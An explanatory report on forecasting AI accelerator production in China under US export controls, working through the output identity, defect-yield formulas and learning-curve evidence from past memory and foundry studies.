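# Using manufacturing learning curves to forecast AI chip output in sanctioned countries

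## What is being forecast and what the sanctions restrict

A learning curve describes how a manufacturer's products tend to get cheaper and better as it makes more of them. When a chip factory starts a new process, for example, many of the chips on each wafer are defective. Over months of production, its engineers trace the faults, and the same machines then produce more saleable chips. Analysts have decades of records of this improvement, nearly all from factories that were free to buy the best equipment.

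Since 2019 the United States, later joined by the Netherlands and Japan, has cut China off from the most advanced chipmaking machines, and since 2022 from the most capable AI accelerators, the packaged chips that train and run AI models. The number of accelerators China can make itself has therefore become a policy question. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia, the American market leader, sell its H200 accelerator to Chinese customers. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, attributes that decision partly to a belief that Huawei, China's leading designer of such chips, was becoming a serious competitor. McGuire argues from a forecast of Huawei's production that this belief was wrong.

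### From wafer to finished accelerator

Production starts with a wafer, a disc of silicon usually 300 mm across. A factory spends months printing circuit patterns on it layer by layer with lithography machines, then cuts it into rectangular pieces called dies. In an accelerator, the logic die does the computing. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing power, puts the largest printable die at about 850 mm², so designers place several dies side by side to get more computing power in one product. Huawei's best accelerator of 2025, the Ascend 910C, has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each. Its successor, the Ascend 950, has two of about 400 mm² each.

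A logic die gets its data from high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a vertical stack of memory dies placed next to it. Both sit on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with thousands of fine wires running through it. Packaging joins these parts into one working device. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator, for example, combines two large logic dies with eight stacks of HBM. If packaging fails, the manufacturer usually loses good logic dies and good memory too.

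People use "chip" to mean either a single die or a whole package, which causes much confusion in published forecasts.

### The output identity

IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, makes the basic point about supply. Every finished accelerator needs advanced logic wafers, HBM and advanced packaging, so whichever is scarcest sets the total. Written out:

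> **Finished units** = the smallest of (logic route, memory route, packaging route)
>
> **Logic route** = wafer starts × share allotted to accelerators × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per package × packaging yield

Wafer starts are the wafers a factory begins processing in the period. The share used for AI chips matters because phone processors and other products compete for the same lines. Die yield is the fraction of dies that work, and packaging yield is the fraction of packages that work after assembly. The memory route is the supply of usable HBM stacks divided by the number each package needs, times packaging yield. The packaging route is the number of packages the assembly lines can start, times packaging yield. Dies or memory left over from earlier years are added to the corresponding route.

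The number of dies per wafer depends mostly on geometry. For a wafer of diameter d and a die of area A, a common approximation is πd²/4A − πd/√(2A). The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's, and the second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. A 300 mm wafer holds about 80 dies the size of the 910C's, or about 143 the size of the 950's.

Suppose, using invented round numbers, that a country starts 10,000 advanced wafers a month and uses half of them for accelerators, or 60,000 wafers a year. At 80 dies per wafer, that is 4.8 million dies. With a die yield of 40%, 1.92 million work, which is enough for 960,000 two-die packages. After a packaging yield of 90%, the logic supply is enough for 864,000 accelerators. If learning raises die yield to 60%, it is enough for about 1.3 million. But if the country has memory for only 600,000 accelerators, it finishes 600,000 either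 way, and the extra dies go unused.

Changing the design can matter as much as learning. Even if the factory doesn't improve and yield stays at 40%, switching to the smaller dies raises the logic-route estimate from 864,000 to about 1.54 million units. The actual gain would be larger because a small die is less likely to contain a defect (the next section gives the yield formulas). Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei shrank the 950's dies.

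### What counts as output

Estimates of Huawei's 2025 production differ by a factor of four. McGuire cites the US Commerce Department, which said in June 2025 that China would make 200,000 AI chips, and people familiar with Huawei's plans, who said 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire also added a deliberately aggressive case of 800,000, double the highest public estimate at the time. Epoch AI later estimated 800,000 for the same year. The figures differ partly because outsiders have no audited count to check against, and partly because the estimates cover different things.

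One estimate in McGuire's collection shows the gap between capacity and completed products. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, judged that Huawei could produce as many as 1.5 million dies in 2025 but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished accelerators, because of a shortage of HBM. Counting each die as an accelerator would overstate output at least fivefold. Even halving the die count to allow for two dies per package would leave 750,000, far more than SemiAnalysis expected Huawei to complete. Shipments can also differ from the number of accelerators completed, since some may sit in stock or in customs.

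The source of the dies matters even more for studying manufacturing learning. McGuire reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, illicitly produced nearly three million Ascend dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. That is enough for almost 1.5 million two-die packages, nearly twice Epoch AI's figure for Huawei's total output in 2025. Epoch AI also cites a teardown of a 910C that found TSMC logic dies and South Korean memory. McGuire suggests that most or even all 910B and 910C chips may contain TSMC dies. If so, we can learn very little from the 2025 totals about how well Chinese factories were doing.

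Domestic output here means accelerators whose logic dies were made in the sanctioned country, wherever their memory came from. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Huawei Ascend chips, of which 430,000 are 910Cs and 1.07 million are 950s. It expects the 950 to depend much more than the 910C on SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. The 950 count is therefore the better guide to domestic output, though nobody outside the companies can tell exactly how many Ascends have domestically made logic dies. Ascend counts also leave out chips from Cambricon and other Chinese designers, which compete for the same advanced wafers.

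A forecast can also measure output in units or in computing power. Computing power is usually expressed in H100-equivalents, which divide a chip's rated throughput by that of the H100, an Nvidia accelerator that began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI converts its figure of 1.5 million Ascends to 880,000 H100-equivalents, and Nvidia's 5.9 million units in the same year to 23 million. Huawei's output is thus a quarter of Nvidia's in units but less than 4% in computing power. The scale is imperfect because it ignores memory and software. McGuire cites researchers at DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, who found that a 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, although the two chips' specifications are closer than that.

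Unit counts and H100-equivalents can move in opposite directions. The 950 uses about 40% less logic silicon than the 910C it replaces, so the same number of wafers yields more units, but each unit has a lower rated throughput. A doubling of units from 2025 to 2026 would therefore not by itself be evidence of learning at SMIC.

### The restrictions, 2019 to December 2026

The controls came in stages and affected different terms of the identity. In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List, which bars suppliers from selling American technology to listed organisations without a licence. In 2020 it extended the restriction to foreign factories that use American tools, which ended Huawei's lawful access to TSMC and left it dependent on domestic or smuggled dies.

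Only ASML, a Dutch company, sells extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns in the fewest steps. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has withheld the licence to export them to China since 2019, and ASML has never shipped one there. Chinese factories instead use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which need more steps and give lower yields.

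In October 2022 the Commerce Department banned exports to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, which was released in 2020. It also restricted exports of equipment to Chinese factories making advanced logic chips and barred Americans from supporting those factories. The Netherlands and Japan introduced equipment licensing in 2023. That October the United States tightened its chip and equipment restrictions, extending them to the A800 and H800, whose performance Nvidia had reduced to comply with the earlier limits. In December 2024 the United States also restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese buyers could legally import HBM until then, and they are still using their stockpiles to make chips.

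Policy on finished chips then became erratic. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* recounts that the administration halted exports of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip designed to comply with the rules, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. The H200 decision followed in December, and a January 2026 rule implemented it through case-by-case licences. Exporters must certify that Chinese orders will not reduce supply to American customers, and shipments to China may not exceed half the volume shipped for use in the United States. IFP estimated that the rule could allow exports of up to a million chips, which would provide about four times the computing power China could manufacture domestically in 2026.

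Far fewer arrived. Nvidia shipped its first H200s to China only in the summer of 2026 (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*). It sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in the quarter to 25 October, according to Reuters reporting in AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At the $27,000 per chip that IFP reports for Chinese orders, that is at most about 90,000 accelerators. Another 600,000 or so sat in Hong Kong because Beijing, which wants to reduce its dependence on American technology, withheld approval for large imports. On 17 November Nvidia said it was no longer shipping. That decision may change, since Nvidia announced it in the 11 days between the resignation and reinstatement of its chief executive, Jensen Huang, as ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026) notes. None of these chips enters the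 identity for domestic output, but they affect it indirectly. A Chinese AI company that cannot get an H200 is a customer for Huawei's Ascend, which gives Huawei a reason to claim a larger share of SMIC's wafers.

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect two days after Nvidia's statement. Its main target is Chinese companies renting large amounts of computing power in data centres abroad. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which the bureau considers likely smuggling routes. The part relevant to output affects foundries and packaging firms outside China, which must already presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre product unless they can show otherwise. The rule removes some of the ways to rebut that presumption, depending on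 where the chip's designer is headquartered, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That should make it harder to repeat the episode in which TSMC made Huawei's dies.

Much of the 2026 argument over equipment was about the MATCH Act, a US bill that would stop ASML from selling or servicing chip machines in China, putting up to $9 billion of sales at risk (IO+, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026). Its targets include immersion DUV, the best lithography China can still import. Allied governments would have 150 days to align their own controls (EconoTimes, *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access*, 2026). In July members of Congress moved to add the bill and two other China measures to the annual defence act (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat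 to global supply chains*, 2026). ASML, which expects China to provide about a fifth of its 2026 sales, objected that the law would speed up China's development of competing machines (Zhang, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, 2026). The Dutch government also opposes the bill, and by early December it looked likely to be delayed until 2027 (IO+, *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027*, 2026).

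The servicing clause matters to a forecast because a ban on spare parts and maintenance could reduce the wafer starts China already has, whereas a ban on new machines limits how fast they can grow. More production experience would not make up for a scanner that has stopped working.

### Which sanctioned countries make accelerators

American controls on advanced chips cover countries under US arms embargoes, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, but China is the only one known to make accelerators in quantity. Russia has capable processor designers, but they relied on TSMC until it cut them off in 2022. Its main domestic chipmaker, Mikron, works at around 90 nm, many generations behind the 7 nm class that SMIC uses for Ascend chips. Russia has no accelerator output to forecast, but it and the Soviet Union before it are useful examples of a chip industry under embargo.

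For China, different factors determine each term of the logic route. Huawei's designers set the die size, which determines the dies per wafer and the dies per package. Company managers and officials divide the wafers between accelerators and phones. Wafer starts depend mainly on how many machines the factories have and can keep running, which export controls limit, though experienced staff can process somewhat more wafers with the same equipment. Practice most directly improves die yield, packaging yield and the corresponding yields in the memory factories. Yield cannot exceed 100%, so a factory that already gets 40% of its dies to work can multiply its output by at most 2.5 through better yield, whereas adding machines has no such limit. A forecast therefore has to establish which terms of the identity a learning curve can predict, and how much of China's growth in output those terms can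 account for.

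## Yield formulas and learning curves

Practice improves die yield more directly than any other term in the output identity. Forecasting yield requires a formula that converts a wafer's defect density into the share of dies that work, and a learning curve that describes how defect density falls as the factory gains experience.

### From defects to yield

Leachman (2014), in *Yield Modeling and Analysis*, a set of lecture notes from the University of California, Berkeley, defines a defect as any physical anomaly that makes a circuit fail. A stray particle that shorts two wires is one example, and a pinhole in an insulating film is another. Suppose that defects land on a wafer at random, independently of one another, with an average density of D per square centimetre. A die of area A then collects A × D defects on average, and the number on any one die follows a Poisson distribution, the standard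 distribution for counts of rare, independent events. The die works only if it has no defects, so the yield is:

> Y = e^(−A·D)

Rearranging the Poisson yield formula gives D = −ln(Y)/A, so an outsider who knows one chip's yield (Y) and area (A) can estimate the defect density of the process (D). They can then use it to estimate the yield of a chip of another size.

In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) took apart a Kirin 9030, a Huawei phone processor, and found a die of about 140 mm². SMIC makes it on N+3, its third-generation 7 nm process, which Epoch AI says it also uses for Huawei's Ascend 950 AI chip. Neither Huawei nor SMIC publishes yields, but if the phone chip has an area of 137 mm² and 70% of the dies work, the defect density is −ln(0.70)/1.37, or about 0.26 per cm². At that density, about 35% of dies would work at 400 mm², 18% at 665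 mm² and 12% at 800 mm².

For comparison, Feng and Ma (2022), in *Chiplet Actuary*, a cost model for products with several dies, used 0.13 defects per cm² for TSMC's 7 nm process early in its mass production. They inferred this figure from public data, and it would give a 59% yield for a 400 mm² die.

At the fixed 40% yield used in the previous section, switching from the 910C's dies to the 950's raised output by about 80%. The gain is much larger when yield is calculated with the formula. A wafer with 80 dies at 18% yield produces about 14 good ones, and a wafer with 143 dies at 35% yield produces about 50, or 3.6 times as many.

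TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argues that N+3 works for phone chips, but that yields on much larger data-centre dies will be too low to make it viable. The yield arithmetic supports this conclusion for 800 mm² dies, but it's less clear at 400 mm², where a buyer with few alternatives may accept 50 good dies per wafer.

Splitting a processor into two dies helps only if the factory tests them before assembly. At a 35% yield per 400 mm² die, the chance that two untested dies both work is 12%, the same as the yield of a single 800 mm² die. Testing first lets the manufacturer throw away the bad dies and pair the good ones.

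### Clustered defects and other complications

Leachman notes that defect density varies widely from chip to chip, wafer to wafer and batch to batch, and that defects tend to cluster. Clustering raises yield for a given average density, because several defects on one die do no more harm than one. For example, if two wafers of 400 mm² dies each have 0.26 defects per cm², both yield 35%. If one wafer has no defects and the other has 0.52 per cm², the average density is the same, but the yields are 100% and 12%, for an average of 56%.

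To allow for this, B. T. Murphy of Bell Labs proposed in 1964 that D should itself vary according to some distribution f(D), so that the expected yield is the average of the Poisson formula over that distribution:

> Y = ∫ e^(−A·D) f(D) dD

Different choices of f(D) give different formulas. Write D₀ for the average density. A triangular distribution between zero and 2D₀ gives the formula that engineers call the Murphy model:

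> Y = [(1 − e^(−A·D₀)) / (A·D₀)]²

An exponential distribution gives the Seeds model, Y = 1/(1 + A·D₀). A gamma distribution gives the negative binomial model:

> Y = (1 + A·D₀/α)^(−α)

The cluster parameter α measures how evenly defects are spread, with low values meaning strong clustering. A factory can estimate it from inspection data as μ²/(σ² − μ), where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the number of defects per die. At α = 1 the negative binomial is the Seeds model, at about 5 it is close to Murphy's model, and at 10 or more Leachman treats it as the Poisson model. *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* gives a lower threshold, with clustering effectively disappearing at 4 or 5.

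Leachman finds the Poisson formula accurate for dies under 0.25 cm² or when A × D is below 1. For larger dies, the negative binomial formula is potentially the most accurate, but it needs a value for α, and engineers without one often use Murphy's formula. The 400 mm² die in the example has an average of 1.04 defects (A × D), just above Leachman's limit for the Poisson formula.

Some yield losses come from causes other than random defects, such as uneven films near the wafer's edge or a badly levelled exposure that leaves part of the pattern missing. Leachman calls these systematic losses and represents them with a separate factor, Yₛ, in the formula Y = Yₛ·e^(−A·D). In a 2002–2003 survey of five companies' factories, Leachman and C. Neil Berglund compared selected products and found that systematic losses exceeded baseline random losses in all but one case. To compare dies of different sizes,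 they assumed that half of the total yield loss was systematic and did not depend on die area.

The table applies each formula to the same observation, a 137 mm² phone chip with a 70% yield. The last column uses the half-and-half split from the survey.

| | Poisson | Murphy | Negative binomial, α = 3 | Seeds | Poisson with half the loss systematic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implied defects per cm² | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.14 |
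| Yield at 400 mm² | 35% | 38% | 39% | 44% | 48% |
| Yield at 665 mm² | 18% | 22% | 24% | 32% | 33% |
| Yield at 800 mm² | 12% | 17% | 19% | 29% | 27% |

The same phone-chip yield is compatible with a yield of anywhere from 35% to 48% for a 400 mm² die, depending on the formula. Reducing die size from 665 to 400 mm² multiplies good dies per wafer by 3.6 under Poisson but only 2.4 under Seeds. Epoch AI attributes the 950's smaller dies to yield falling exponentially with area, which relies on the Poisson assumption of uniform defect density. The last column may be too optimistic, since Leachman notes that edge losses get worse with larger dies.

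A factory can use its own data to estimate how yield changes with die area. Leachman describes a method called windowing, in which engineers take a map of working and failed dies, treat neighbouring pairs as one die of twice the area, and count the pairs in which both dies work. They repeat this with groups of three, four and so on. A group of three 137 mm² phone chips covers 411 mm², so SMIC could estimate the yield of an accelerator die of about that size from its phone wafers before making any, but outsiders don't have the maps to do the same.

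Yield also depends on what the manufacturer counts as a working die. An accelerator contains many identical computing cores, so a designer can include spares or sell a die with a defective core as a lower grade. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) calculates an effective yield that includes dies rescued in this way. Suppose that cores occupy three quarters of the 400 mm² die and the manufacturer accepts one defective core. At 0.26 defects per cm², the Poisson yield then rises from 35% to 63%. A reported yield is hard to interpret unless it is clear which dies were counted.

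### Wright's law

In 1936 the American aircraft engineer T. P. Wright published a relationship between the cost of aeroplanes and the number built. Economists now apply it to many products:

> C(n) = C₁ · n^(−b)

Here n is the cumulative number of units made, C₁ is the cost of the first unit and b is the learning exponent. Each doubling of n multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), so the learning rate is 1 − 2^(−b). An exponent of 0.32 gives a learning rate of 20%. At that rate, a tenfold increase in cumulative output cuts unit cost by a little over half.

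Peltokorpi and Jaber, in *Potential Models of Group Learning in Production*, point out that the formula approaches zero as n grows, which no real process can do. They describe a plateau version that adds a fixed component practice can't reduce.

Wright's law measures experience by cumulative output, while many yield models use calendar time. When output grows at a steady exponential rate, the two fit the data equally well, because cumulative output then grows exponentially too. Their forecasts differ once growth stops, as it might in a country that can't buy more machines. At a learning rate of 20%, a factory whose cumulative output doubles every year cuts its unit cost by 49% in three years. A factory that makes the same number of chips every year needs seven years for the same reduction, because its cumulative output doubles between the end of the first year and the end of the second, again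 by the end of the fourth and again by the end of the eighth. If improvement depends mostly on elapsed time, because engineers keep working through a list of faults, the second factory's unit cost would fall much faster than that.

### How defect density falls

For yield forecasts it's usual to apply the learning curve to defect density and then convert to yield with one of the formulas above. Density is a better measure of learning than yield because it doesn't change with die size. A common form has the density decaying over time towards a floor:

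> D(t) = D_f + (D₀ − D_f) · e^(−kt)

D₀ is now the density at the start of production, D_f is the floor and k is the decay rate. The alternative replaces time with cumulative wafers W, giving D(W) = D_f + (D₀ − D_f)·(W/W₀)^(−b), a Wright curve that levels off at D_f.

*Yield learning curve models in semiconductor manufacturing* (Tirkel, 2013) compares the traditional power curve of cumulative output with models that combine power and exponential functions of output, elapsed time and production rate. Tirkel prefers to give each manufacturing step its own exponential learning curve and multiply the curves together. This produces an S-shaped curve for the whole process, which Tirkel finds closer to practice than earlier models of total yield.

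The yield curve is S-shaped because total yield is the product of the yields at every step. In a process with 500 steps, if 99.5% of dies survive each step, only 8% survive all of them. At 99.8% per step, 37% survive, and at 99.9%, 61% do. Reaching 90% takes 99.98% per step. Early improvements barely raise the total, later ones raise it quickly, and the last few percentage points come slowly.

Exponential decay of D in the Poisson formula gives the same pattern. Without the floor, yield rises fastest when A × D equals 1, which corresponds to a yield of 37%. The 400 mm² die in the example is almost exactly at that point. If k is 0.045 a month, its yield can rise by at most about 1.7 percentage points a month, and the pace slows from there. A forecaster who extends the recent trend from this stage in a straight line will therefore overshoot.

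*Compound Learning Curve Model for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ha, 2010) combined a power law with an S-shaped growth curve and fitted the result to the defect density of five generations of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, between 1978 and 1994. The final model included cumulative output, the width of the printed lines and transistor size, and accounted for about 96% of the variation in 102 quarterly observations. Because the model was fitted to those same observations, this doesn't show that it can forecast. Ha also lacked records from individual factories and interpolated quarterly output from annual shipments.

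Ha reviews two other models that make different assumptions about what improves. In Gruber's 1994 model, experience raises the ceiling that yield approaches. In Hatch and Mowery's 1998 model, defect density depends on both company-wide and factory-specific knowledge. A factory that introduces a new process keeps the company-wide knowledge but loses some of its own, so its learning curve partly restarts.

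### What these curves can't tell us about volume

Yield cannot exceed 100%, so the gain from improving it is limited. A factory that goes from 30% to 90% triples its output from the same wafers, but it cannot do so again. Even that is optimistic for large dies, since a 90% yield at 400 mm² would need a Poisson defect density of 0.026 per cm², a tenth of the density in the example. Wright's law has no such limit. If the cost of a wafer stays constant and all the learning comes from yield, a learning rate of 20% means that yield rises by a quarter with each doubling of cumulative output. Starting from 35%, it would reach 85% after four doublings and an impossible 107% after five. Costs can fall for longer in practice because companies also change the design, the wafer size or the process node, but forecasters have to predict those changes separately.

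Using Wright's law to forecast output is also circular. To find the cost in 2028, a forecaster has to enter cumulative output up to 2028, which includes the output they are trying to forecast. Good dies per month equal wafer starts per month × dies per wafer × the yield at the current level of experience. The learning curve gives only the yield, and it is consistent with any path for wafer starts. Some forecasters avoid this problem by assuming that cumulative output will keep doubling at its past pace, which amounts to an unexamined forecast of capacity.

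That assumption is somewhat reasonable in an open market, where lower costs bring in more buyers and the revenue pays for more machines. Under equipment controls, a factory may have customers and money but be unable to buy the machines, so the forecaster needs an independent estimate of wafer starts. Raising yield can also reduce capacity. All but one of the companies in Leachman's survey had begun running the most critical layers of each wafer through the same lithography machine, which made production less efficient but raised yield by enough to be worthwhile. A forecast that assumes this higher yield must also account for the lower throughput.

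The output identity takes the smallest of the logic, memory and packaging routes, so learning in one route adds nothing while another limits output. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, identified HBM as the bottleneck for Huawei, and Epoch AI built its 2026 estimate from the supply of each kind of memory. If HBM is the bottleneck, SMIC could double its die yield this year without increasing the number of finished accelerators, though it could store the extra dies for later. But packaging yield appears in all three routes, so improving it raises output whichever route is smallest.

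### How uncertainty spreads over three years

Even if outsiders know exactly how many wafers a fab starts, they still have to guess the starting defect density, decay rate and floor needed to forecast yield.

Press reports give a wide range for the starting yield. Before Huawei returned to making its own phone processors in late 2023, an analyst at Nomura put SMIC's 7 nm yield at about 50%, according to *Huawei's Breakthrough 7nm Chips Projected at 50% Yield* in Tom's Hardware. On a 137 mm² die, that would mean 0.5 defects per cm². In *Huawei reportedly facing bad AI chip yields*, Tom's Hardware covered a claim that only 20% of Ascend 910B processors worked, but doubted it because production at that level would make no financial sense. Tom's Hardware also relates that Bloomberg later reported a yield of about 20% for the largest dies of Cambricon, another Chinese designer. A 20% yield on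 a die between 400 and 800 mm² implies 0.2 to 0.4 defects per cm².

Knowing the process node doesn't narrow the range of plausible defect densities much. Two companies in Leachman's survey, both making 180 nm chips, had baseline defect densities of 0.12 and 1.44. Cost models also use different values. *CATCH* (2025), a tool for designing products with several dies, uses 0.005 per mm² (0.5 per cm²) at 3 nm, nearly four times Feng and Ma's figure for early 7 nm.

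The next table shows the yield of a 400 mm² die over three years, calculated with the Poisson formula. The starting defect densities of 0.16, 0.26 and 0.50 correspond to phone-chip yields of 80%, 70% and 50%. The decay rates of 0.015, 0.045 and 0.080 a month are the worst, average and best that Leachman found for the 350 nm generation in the late 1990s. Leachman measured the decline in yield loss, so applying those rates to defect density is an approximation. Every row assumes a defect density floor of 0.10.

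| Starting density (per cm²) | Decay | Yield at start | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | slow | 14% | 18% | 22% | 26% |
| 0.50 | average | 14% | 26% | 39% | 49% |
| 0.26 | slow | 35% | 39% | 43% | 46% |
| 0.26 | average | 35% | 46% | 54% | 59% |
| 0.26 | fast | 35% | 52% | 61% | 65% |
| 0.16 | average | 53% | 58% | 62% | 64% |
| 0.16 | fast | 53% | 61% | 65% | 66% |

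After one year, the starting density matters most. With average decay, the three starting densities give yields from 26% to 58%, while changing only the decay rate in the middle case gives 39% to 52%. By the third year, the decay rate matters more. Yields then differ by up to 19 percentage points across decay rates and by up to 15 across starting densities. Good information about SMIC's current yield would therefore greatly improve a forecast for next year but help less with one for 2029.

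The floor, which the table holds fixed, is the largest source of uncertainty by the third year. In the middle case, a floor of 0.05 defects per cm² gives a yield of 69% after three years, and a floor of 0.20 gives 43%. The higher floor is plausible because the factories Leachman studied seemed unable to get yield loss on a 50 mm² die below 10%, even on mature processes. That loss is equivalent to about 0.2 defects per cm² if defects caused all of it. A low floor is possible too, since TSMC's first 7 nm process also did without EUV, and Feng and Ma's figure for 7 nm early in mass production was already 0.13. SMIC's defect density may level off higher than TSMC's did, because Ahmad and Wagner found that N+3 needs more patterning steps for its finest wires than TSMC's comparable N6 process, and each extra step can introduce defects.

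Across the rows, yield after three years could be anywhere from 26% to 66%. Growth in output per wafer varies even more, from about 1.2-fold to 3.6-fold. It is largest in the row that starts at 14% yield and improves at the average rate, and smallest in the two rows that start at 53%, because a factory that starts with good yields has less room to improve.

All these figures assume that SMIC stays on N+3. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to move to the denser N+4 process, and Ahmad and Wagner think that step will be harder than the one from N+2 to N+3. If N+4 starts at 0.50 defects per cm², the yield of a 400 mm² die would begin at 14%, however much SMIC had improved N+3 by then.

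## What past chip factories show about learning

Because outsiders can't observe SMIC's yields, most forecasters use figures from other factories. Economists have estimated learning rates from the prices and shipments of a few dozen chipmakers, and researchers at Berkeley persuaded several companies to share their defect records. Almost all of these companies could buy the equipment they wanted and deal freely with foreign suppliers and customers, and the studies suggest that this freedom strongly affected how fast they improved.

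### Memory chips, 1974 to 1992

For years the standard learning rate for chips was 28%. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) traced that figure to a 1979 US Commerce Department study, which took average prices and total output for 1964 to 1975 from a Morgan Stanley newsletter. The study did not control for other factors and probably counted only American production.

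Irwin and Klenow had much better data, covering quarterly DRAM shipments by 32 companies from 1974 to 1992 and seven generations of chip, from 4 kilobits to 16 megabits. DRAM from different companies is largely interchangeable, so it sells at about the same price, which makes the analysis easier. The results are also directly relevant to AI accelerators, which use HBM made of stacked DRAM dies.

Companies don't publish what each chip costs them, so Irwin and Klenow inferred it. They assumed that each company chooses its output in response to its rivals' output. Under that assumption a company with a large market share earns a larger margin, and an economist who knows the market price, the company's share and how strongly buyers react to price can work out its cost. Irwin and Klenow then related cost to experience, which they defined as:

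> experience = own output + α × output of other companies in the same country + γ × output of companies abroad

All the outputs are cumulative. The weights α and γ measure how much a company learns from a chip that someone else makes, relative to one it makes itself.

Irwin and Klenow found that cost fell by an average of 20% with each doubling of experience, with estimates for individual chip generations between 14% and 29%. A company learned about three times as much from a chip it made itself as from one made by a rival, whether the rival was in the same country (an average weight of 0.28, against 1 for the company's own chips) or abroad (0.32). But a company's rivals together usually made more than three times as many chips as it did, so they contributed more to its experience in total. Japanese companies learned at the same speed as others, although many Americans at the time thought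 they had steeper learning curves.

The average learning rate is more reliable than the estimates for single chip generations. When Irwin and Klenow let costs fall with calendar time as well as with experience, the average only dropped to 18%. But the estimate for the 1-megabit chip went from 18% to 1%, and the one for the 4-megabit chip from 19% to 32%. Time and cumulative output rise together during a ramp, so researchers often can't separate their effects.

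Experience mostly didn't carry over to the next generation of chips. It made an economically meaningful difference in only two of the seven cases that Irwin and Klenow tested. When the 64-kilobit chip arrived, seven companies with no production experience entered the market and five others left. In the wider industry, Cabral and Leiblein (2001), in *Adoption of a Process Innovation with Learning‐by‐Doing*, found that companies with production experience in one generation were more likely to adopt the next, but found no sign that experience with older technologies helped. If logic chips follow the memory pattern, SMIC's work on N+3 will give it only a modest head start on N+4, and its many years of making much older chips will give it even less.

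Korea is the most encouraging precedent for a latecomer. Samsung's share of the world memory market grew from almost nothing in 1984 to about a tenth by 1993. *The learning curve and the yield factor* (Chung, 2001) tracks the yields of Korean memory makers by company and generation. Yield is a more direct measure of learning than price, which also depends on competition and profit margins. Forecasters would like to have similar data for SMIC.

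The Korean companies didn't start from nothing, though. According to Okuyama (2014), in *半導体の歴史*, a Japanese history of the chip industry, Samsung's founder Lee Byung-chul thought that spending time on basic research would only widen the gap with the leaders. Samsung instead acquired chip designs from Micron in the United States and manufacturing processes from Japan. Korea's record therefore shows how quickly a company can improve after buying a working process, and a sanctioned country may not be able to buy one.

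### What foundries learn from abroad

The study most relevant to SMIC covers foundries, which manufacture chips that other companies design. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) uses 17,089 responses to a quarterly survey of chip designers that own no factories. The designers reported how many wafers they bought between 2004 and 2019, what they paid and which country the wafers came from. The survey covers about a fifth of the wafers such companies buy worldwide, and the sample excludes memory chips.

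Like Irwin and Klenow, Goldberg and colleagues inferred costs from prices with a model of competition. They then estimated how cost varies with experience, after allowing for wages, chip complexity and fixed differences between countries, technologies and quarters. They repeated the estimate twice, defining experience more broadly each time.

| What counts as experience | Exponent | Learning rate | 95% confidence interval |
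|---|---|---|---|
| Own output in the same technology | −0.07 | 4.5% | 3.6% to 5.4% |
| Also own output in other technologies | −0.19 | 12.4% | 6.3% to 18.1% |
| Also other countries' output in the same technology | −0.36 | 22.3% | 16.4% to 27.9% |

The estimate grows fivefold because of how latecomers price their wafers. Taiwan and Japan were first to make 90 nm chips, and they charged high prices that they then cut quickly. China entered later at a much lower price, which then fell slowly. If foundries are assumed to learn only from their own production, China's nearly flat prices look like very slow learning and pull the estimate down. If foundries can also learn from others, China's low starting price can be explained by what Taiwan and Japan had already worked out. Other latecomers show the same pattern, and Goldberg and colleagues use it to measure how much knowledge crosses borders.

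The percentages also measure different things, which is easy to miss. The 4.5% is the fall in cost when a foundry's own output in a technology doubles. The 22.3% is the fall when its total weighted experience doubles, and in the broadest version that total is:

> experience = 1 + own output in the same technology + 0.18 × own output in other technologies + 0.14 × other countries' output in the same technology

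Suppose a foundry has made 1 unit of a chip generation and nothing else, while factories abroad have made 50, in arbitrary units. Its experience is 1 + 1 + 7 = 9. Making another unit doubles its own output but raises its experience only to 10, so its cost falls by about 4%. A forecaster who applied the 22.3% rate to SMIC's own cumulative output would expect a fall of 22.3%, more than five times as large.

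### Learning after a cutoff

The same numbers allow a rough estimate of how much isolation could raise the foundry's costs. If the foundry had learned nothing from abroad, its experience would be 2 instead of 9, and its costs would be (9/2)^0.36 = 1.72 times as high.

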